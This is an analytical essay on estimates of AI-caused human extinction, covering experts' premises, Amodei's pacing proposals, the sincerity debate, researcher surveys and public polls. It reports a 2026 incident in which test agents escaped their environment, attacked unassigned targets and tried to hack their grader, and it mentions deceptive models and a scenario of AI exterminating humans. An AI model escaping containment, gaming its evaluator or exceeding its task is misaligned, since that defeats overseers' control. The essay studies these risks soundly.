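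If doom required all five premises and they were independent, Yampolskiy would have to be about 99.998% sure of each to reach his figure. He could avoid this by arguing that there are many separate routes to disaster. But unless his figure applies only to a world that builds superintelligence, it also implies that governments have almost no chance of preventing disaster.

Writers even disagree about what "extinction" means. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares count technologically modified descendants as part of humanity. If people turned themselves into such beings and *Homo sapiens* then died out, Yudkowsky and Soares would not call it human extinction, though many of their readers probably would.

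### The premises behind the numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five premises for any AI built with present methods, and they don't think superintelligence is far off. In 2025 MIRI wrote that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. It added that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

Soares's own estimates imply a little less certainty than the book's title does. Assuming the systems Carlsmith describes become possible, Soares's offhand estimates for the remaining steps give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about an 81% chance of disaster. However, he distrusts the method, and Carlsmith's steps concern weaker systems than the book does.

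Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published a detailed story of how the premises might play out. As Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* summarizes it, superintelligent systems sideline people and by the mid-2030s decide that humans are an inconvenience and exterminate them.

The people who give figures of 10 to 25% mostly accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence today. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but does not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to find one. His estimate can still be far below MIRI's, because superintelligence may not arrive within ten years and someone may find a plan before it does. According to Axios, Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment.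 He is less confident about the deaths that would follow, saying that "most people could die".

Amodei (2026) rejects the premise that developers could not learn enough in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he complains that people talk as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. MIRI agrees that choices matter, but thinks the only choice that would save us at present is not to build superintelligence. So they disagree about whether lessons from today's models will still apply to one that could win a conflict with humanity.

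People who think the risk is very low reject different premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to superintelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as arguing that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. That seems a fair reply to the complaint about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't address the need for experiments, which might slow even a very intelligent system.

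Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Parmy Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that "bottlenecks on intelligence" will take years to solve and that AI agents won't be that much better than humans. Olson also recalls the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about extinction is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng is disputing only the urgency of a problem that could become real one day, so his comparison would lose most of its force if superintelligence were a few years off.

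LeCun agrees that AI of human ability is coming, but in a debate with Bengio, quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." Hubinger's post counts against this view, because he thinks the technology is dangerous and works for a company that is developing it. LeCun could reply that Hubinger is wrong about the danger, and that people would stop if it were obvious. But the danger would then have to become obvious before it was too late, and MIRI denies that it will.

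The two sides draw different conclusions from a recent attack by AI agents. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He warns that a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale*, considers the attack a good example of the harm to fear, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

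Nobody was hurt, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The attack is some evidence that capable agents pursue goals in ways their developers didn't intend. It isn't evidence of how much more capable agents will become, which is what Amodei and Newport disagree about.

### Pacing and banning

People who give similar estimates of the risk often respond to it differently. ControlAI quotes Amodei's estimate in its campaign to ban superintelligence, while Amodei runs one of the companies building towards it. Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because an estimate of the risk on the present course doesn't cover how much each alternative would reduce it or what else people would lose. Someone who puts the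 risk at 25% but believes that slower development would remove most of it has little reason to support a ban, while someone who puts it at 5% may want a ban if they think slower development would remove almost none of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei starts with what he thinks a halt would lose. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he now believes companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

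His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to employees' so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

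"Pacing" here does not mean stopping training. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in that year's models was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers something to study, and he believes "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also says any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

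Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. By then, the heads of the leading American companies were more willing to slow down, at least in public, than the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement they would need.

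In the November sequel, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

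In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. Mowshowitz adds that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If Amodei would not, the benefits of AI and his belief in safety alone would have to justify the refusal. His position would then depend heavily on that belief, and a promise to stop could not replace it.

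### The argument that someone else will build it

Another reason Amodei and his colleagues are building the AI they fear is that they expect less careful companies to build it if a careful one stays out. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing AI's self-improvement would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe", as quoted by Olson.

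Suppose a careful company thinks the world faces a 20% chance of catastrophe if it stays out of the race and 15% if it takes part. On those estimates, taking part makes everyone safer, even though the company is helping to build the thing it fears. But both figures apply only if the race continues. If an enforceable halt would lower the chance to 3%, the company should prefer a halt to either option, unless it thinks the lost benefits would outweigh the reduction in risk. So the argument can justify joining a race, but it gives no reason to oppose a ban that binds everyone.

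The 15% may also be too low, because one more strong competitor can make the others hurry. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. He says a company can raise standards this way from second place, but has more influence from the lead, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers woefully inadequate.

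Olson asks why an intelligence explosion would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. It might be much safer if Amodei is right that careful training makes a large difference. MIRI thinks the builder's care makes almost no difference. If so, the superintelligence itself would be the only winner, as ControlAI concludes.

A separate objection is that no company has the right to make this bet for everyone else. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. Amodei told CBS that he would consider some joint governance by elected governments, but that it would be "the work of years". The technology could arrive well before then, by his own forecasts. This objection would hold even if his estimate of the risk were right, because people may reasonably refuse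 a small chance of death that someone else has accepted for them.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people doubt that the companies believe their own warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion when Hubinger posted, and Axios reports that observers saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a common suspicion that the companies forecast doom to assure investors that their product is powerful. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

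Alexander shows that the warnings began before there was anything to sell and do not come mainly from the sellers, which is evidence that they are not a sales technique. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body modelled on NATO. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 is recognizably similar, so he can hardly have invented it for the share sale.

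The people selling AI are not the ones most worried about it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Bengio was working outside the big companies when he began warning about it. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because they are decades old. He said company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are about to build. He thinks they would like someone to defuse the race but don't believe anyone can.

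Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but after talking to people connected with the AI companies, he has come to think that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, people at these companies sincerely fear extinction, though they could still be mistaken.

Nearly all of these writers have something to gain from the views they express. Warnings attract attention for academics and donations for campaign groups, and they sell books. But reassurance has benefits too, especially for people selling AI, so discounting everyone with an interest would exclude many sceptics as well. I think the accusation of insincerity fails for people whose views were on record before they had a product.

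Ahmed's accusation is harder to dismiss, because a company can sincerely fear extinction and still favour rules that suit it. The details of a law would therefore be better evidence of its purpose than anyone's p(doom). Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a smaller competitor would worry about. But in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he says that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

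### Hendrycks's accusation

Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, claims in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and "might risk human extinction to achieve it". If he is right, someone at these companies could have a high p(doom) and still keep developing AI, because they would not regard extinction as the worst outcome.

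The reasoning he fears goes roughly as follows. An impartial utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed every human might go on to build a larger civilization than ours. If enough of its machines could be happy, their happiness might outweigh everything lost with humanity.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers are utilitarians or close to it, raised several objections in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that even someone who wanted flourishing machines would have to solve alignment first, since a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's well-being. Another observed that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can impartially, worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". A utilitarian might also doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear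 that they would suffer.

The first objection removes much of the supposed benefit of recklessness. But someone who expected alignment to succeed might still choose to fill the future with contented machines and leave no room for people.

Other commenters defended impartiality. One complained that Hendrycks rejects it because he dislikes where it leads, and noted that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Hendrycks's own theory, eigenism, also has awkward results. Commenters said it gives more weight to beings more closely connected to oneself, and one reader claimed that by its figures the family dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined. The original poster had praised the essay as well informed and granted that some effective altruists sometimes think this way.

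A few prominent people have said something close to what Hendrycks describes. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. It also names Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as an example. Two famous men are poor evidence of what the staff of AI companies generally believe.

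The evidence about Anthropic is even weaker. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported in November 2026 that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, and an old company slide contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Even wanting to hand over decisions would not mean accepting extinction.

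Émile P. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that attention to people who would hand the world to machines distracts from a much larger group. Torres thinks most of Silicon Valley's futurists want to turn themselves into superior digital beings, and that ordinary humans would die out soon afterwards as useless consumers of resources. Torres grants that some of these futurists sincerely hope for coexistence but finds it implausible, since the new beings would have no reason to keep us. This is close to MIRI's reason for expecting an indifferent superintelligence to kill everyone. The argument is less persuasive here because beings who had once been human might well care about the people they left behind.

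## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters find

The estimates in newspapers come from people who chose to give them, some of whom are famous mainly for their views on AI. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered an opinion. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the best-known series, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

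### The 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone who had published the year before in a leading AI journal or at one of five leading conferences. They had working e-mail addresses for 18,459 people, offered each $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions specified different causes or time limits. In a separate question, every respondent had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

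| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

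Each of these probabilities covers other outcomes besides extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics, Grace says she wanted to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that respondents may have put little of their probability on literal extinction, since some of their written comments described other disasters.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the question about control should have had the lower mean. Its mean was higher by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps describing how the disaster would happen made it easier to imagine. The last question had the lowest mean, although respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would arrive, which should make disaster more likely.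 Having to divide 100% among the possible outcomes may have reminded them that other things could happen.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Most respondents gave low probabilities, and a minority gave very high ones. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost exactly what Grace and her colleagues found on the general question. If the most worried researcher answered 100% instead of 80%, the mean would rise by two percentage points and the median would stay the same.

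The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean is more useful to someone who has to act without knowing which researchers are right, because it includes the higher estimates of the worried minority, who may be right. Neither figure shows how widely the answers vary. On each of the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, according to the peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

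Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and 2,052 (about 10%) responded. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

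The median had doubled in a year, but opinion had probably moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their minds. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was already close to half in 2023, and it was 51% in 2024 with the three extinction questions combined. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The response rate was also lower, so somewhat different people may have answered.

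Estimates still differed greatly. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania puts the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates at 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same policy as a 17% chance, which is to try to make the risk far smaller.

Researchers also came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Portfolio reports that by the end of 2024 that date had moved up to 2042.

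### The people who did not reply

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, so the results could differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. Between 38 and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, the share among all the researchers invited would be only 6 to 8%. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires some evidence about the people who didn't respond.

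AI Impacts points out that such response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found that the expected response rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025. But a low response rate can distort results even when it is typical.

Grace has better evidence that the result did not come from worried enthusiasts being more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of machines smarter than people gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

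This doesn't show how many convinced sceptics declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and two of the twelve who used it said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this reason is, but their answers show that some people do decline because of it.

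Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also responded less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

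AI Impacts' surveys probably underrepresent the researchers building the most advanced systems, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but these don't make up for the underrepresentation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented.

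### Whether the questions presuppose the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objects that the questions assume the risk they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes the framing and reports the complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

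Taken literally, the objection applies only to the question about long-run impact, where respondents are told to assume that very capable machines will exist. The extinction questions don't include that assumption, and anyone could answer 0%. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

Asking people for a percentage may produce estimates that are too high. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked some college graduates to give the existential risk from AI as a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

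AI Impacts replies that someone who really meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It would also be odd if people who answered 5% meant almost zero while the many who answered 10% or 50% meant those numbers literally. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher numbers, even though they have had more opportunity to compare AI with other rare dangers. These are good reasons to think that the researchers weren't just confused about small numbers. They don't show that the usual way of asking is more accurate, and Grace does not claim that it is.

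Estimates also depend heavily on how bad an outcome has to be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died, which helps explain why this result sounds far more alarming than anything AI Impacts found.

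### Whether researchers or forecasters are the better guide

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In their 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047 and of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, these dates should be close together. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

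Grace answers that averaging many poor guesses can give a fairly good one, and that governments have to rely on somebody's guesses anyway. She adds that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which the surveys show is false. That last point holds even if the researchers are bad at forecasting.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the predictions of specialists with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. Karger and colleagues reported that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction but did not count disempowerment, so their question was narrower than the one AI Impacts asked.

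The 169 participants, who also included specialists in other dangers, debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another. The two sides still disagreed almost as much at the end, and they disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war or pandemics.

Superforecasters earn their records on questions that are settled within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, but some of the tournament's shorter-range questions about AI have now been settled. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

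The Institute now runs a standing panel that asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and then checks how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In 2026 the Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's experts also disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

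These misses should raise low estimates of extinction risk to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. Someone who gave 0.38% because superintelligence seemed a century away now has a reason to revise the figure. The misses give no reason to revise an estimate based on the belief that people would keep control of even very capable machines, since nothing in the tournament has tested that belief.

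### Field's survey on why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people with experience of machine learning about the beliefs behind the estimates. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or at most about ten people, were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

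| Statement (abridged) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
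| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that an off switch would work and that the risks were exaggerated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. So the experts disagree about some of the same premises as the public writers, especially whether AI will have goals and whether people could stop it.

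Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and for instrumental convergence the share was 63%. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but by these figures at least 37% had.) The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining its concepts.

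Field's survey can't show that ignorance is the reason for the lack of concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship with which Field was affiliated, so they were bound to be worried and well read. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median estimate of the risk as the whole sample. Familiarity therefore seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. It can't explain why informed critics such as Pope disagree, since they know the arguments and reject them.

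### Concern, priorities and pace

Many AI researchers take existential risk seriously, but few name it as their main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk. A researcher can, without contradiction, give catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Still, if researchers fully believed the 10% estimate, more than 3% would probably put catastrophe first.

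In 2024, 72% of AI researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which would require most of them to give up very little. They disagreed more about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

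Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That looks like a large change from 34%, but some of it could come from the surveys asking different questions, because a researcher might want to slow the few most advanced projects but not the whole field.

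## What public polls find, and how wording changes the answer

Wording affects the public's answers even more than it affects researchers'. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In the same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. The share was 9% for extinction within ten years, and only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Opinion can hardly have changed that much within a month, so most of the difference must come from the wording of the questions.

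### The polls

Newspaper figures from September 2026 were higher. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Asked what should happen next, 48% said AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

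Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

Two other American polls asked whether extinction was likely. YouGov ran one for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the other, a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. YouGov has also repeated its 2023 question about the end of the human race, and MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to name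 likely causes of extinction without showing them a list.

In the table, quotation marks enclose the published wording.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 US adults | Concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov, cited by Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023, US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction, with no time limit | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat |
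| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | At least "moderately likely": 9% and 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | The same survey | The single most likely cause of extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023, US adults | Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
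| Elsey and Moss | 31 July to 2 August 2024, 1,452 British adults | Name three things most likely "to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 US adults | The April 2023 question on concern | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, reported by Android Central | 23 to 27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
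| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, reported by The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

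### What "concerned" and "moderate risk" mean

A person can be concerned about something she thinks very unlikely. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who sees a 1% chance of everyone dying could honestly answer "very concerned". When Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried about AI's harmful effects in their daily lives, 72% said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. Three years later, YouGov (2026) let Americans choose words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 23% chose "scared".

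Replacing "concerned" with "likely" in a poll question may not change the answers much by itself. In spring 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 44% said extinction from AI was likely. Even a small chance of extinction is worth some concern, so if people had treated these as separate questions, many more should have said they were concerned than called extinction likely. Many respondents probably based both answers on the same general unease about AI.

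Quinnipiac's 73% therefore needs further explanation. A system that "could potentially threaten" survival might never do so, and people might overcome the threat if it did, so a respondent could be concerned without expecting anyone to die. Some may also have been thinking of people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but harm covers much more than killing everyone. The warnings earlier that month may also have raised concern.

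In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46% who were concerned about AI doing so in 2023. This is strange because AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about a technology doing it. Some of the gap may reflect when YouGov asked. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were inconsistent in the same way about loss of control, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine.

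The 63% in the Politico poll includes people who answered "moderate" risk, and without them it falls to 37%. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as moderate, and a 5% chance of everyone dying might well seem moderate. The median AI researcher's estimate in 2023 was 5%, so some of the people who chose this answer may agree with a typical researcher and expect humanity to survive. The 17% who answered "almost certain" are far more pessimistic than most researchers. In 2024, three-quarters of researchers put the chance at 25% or less.

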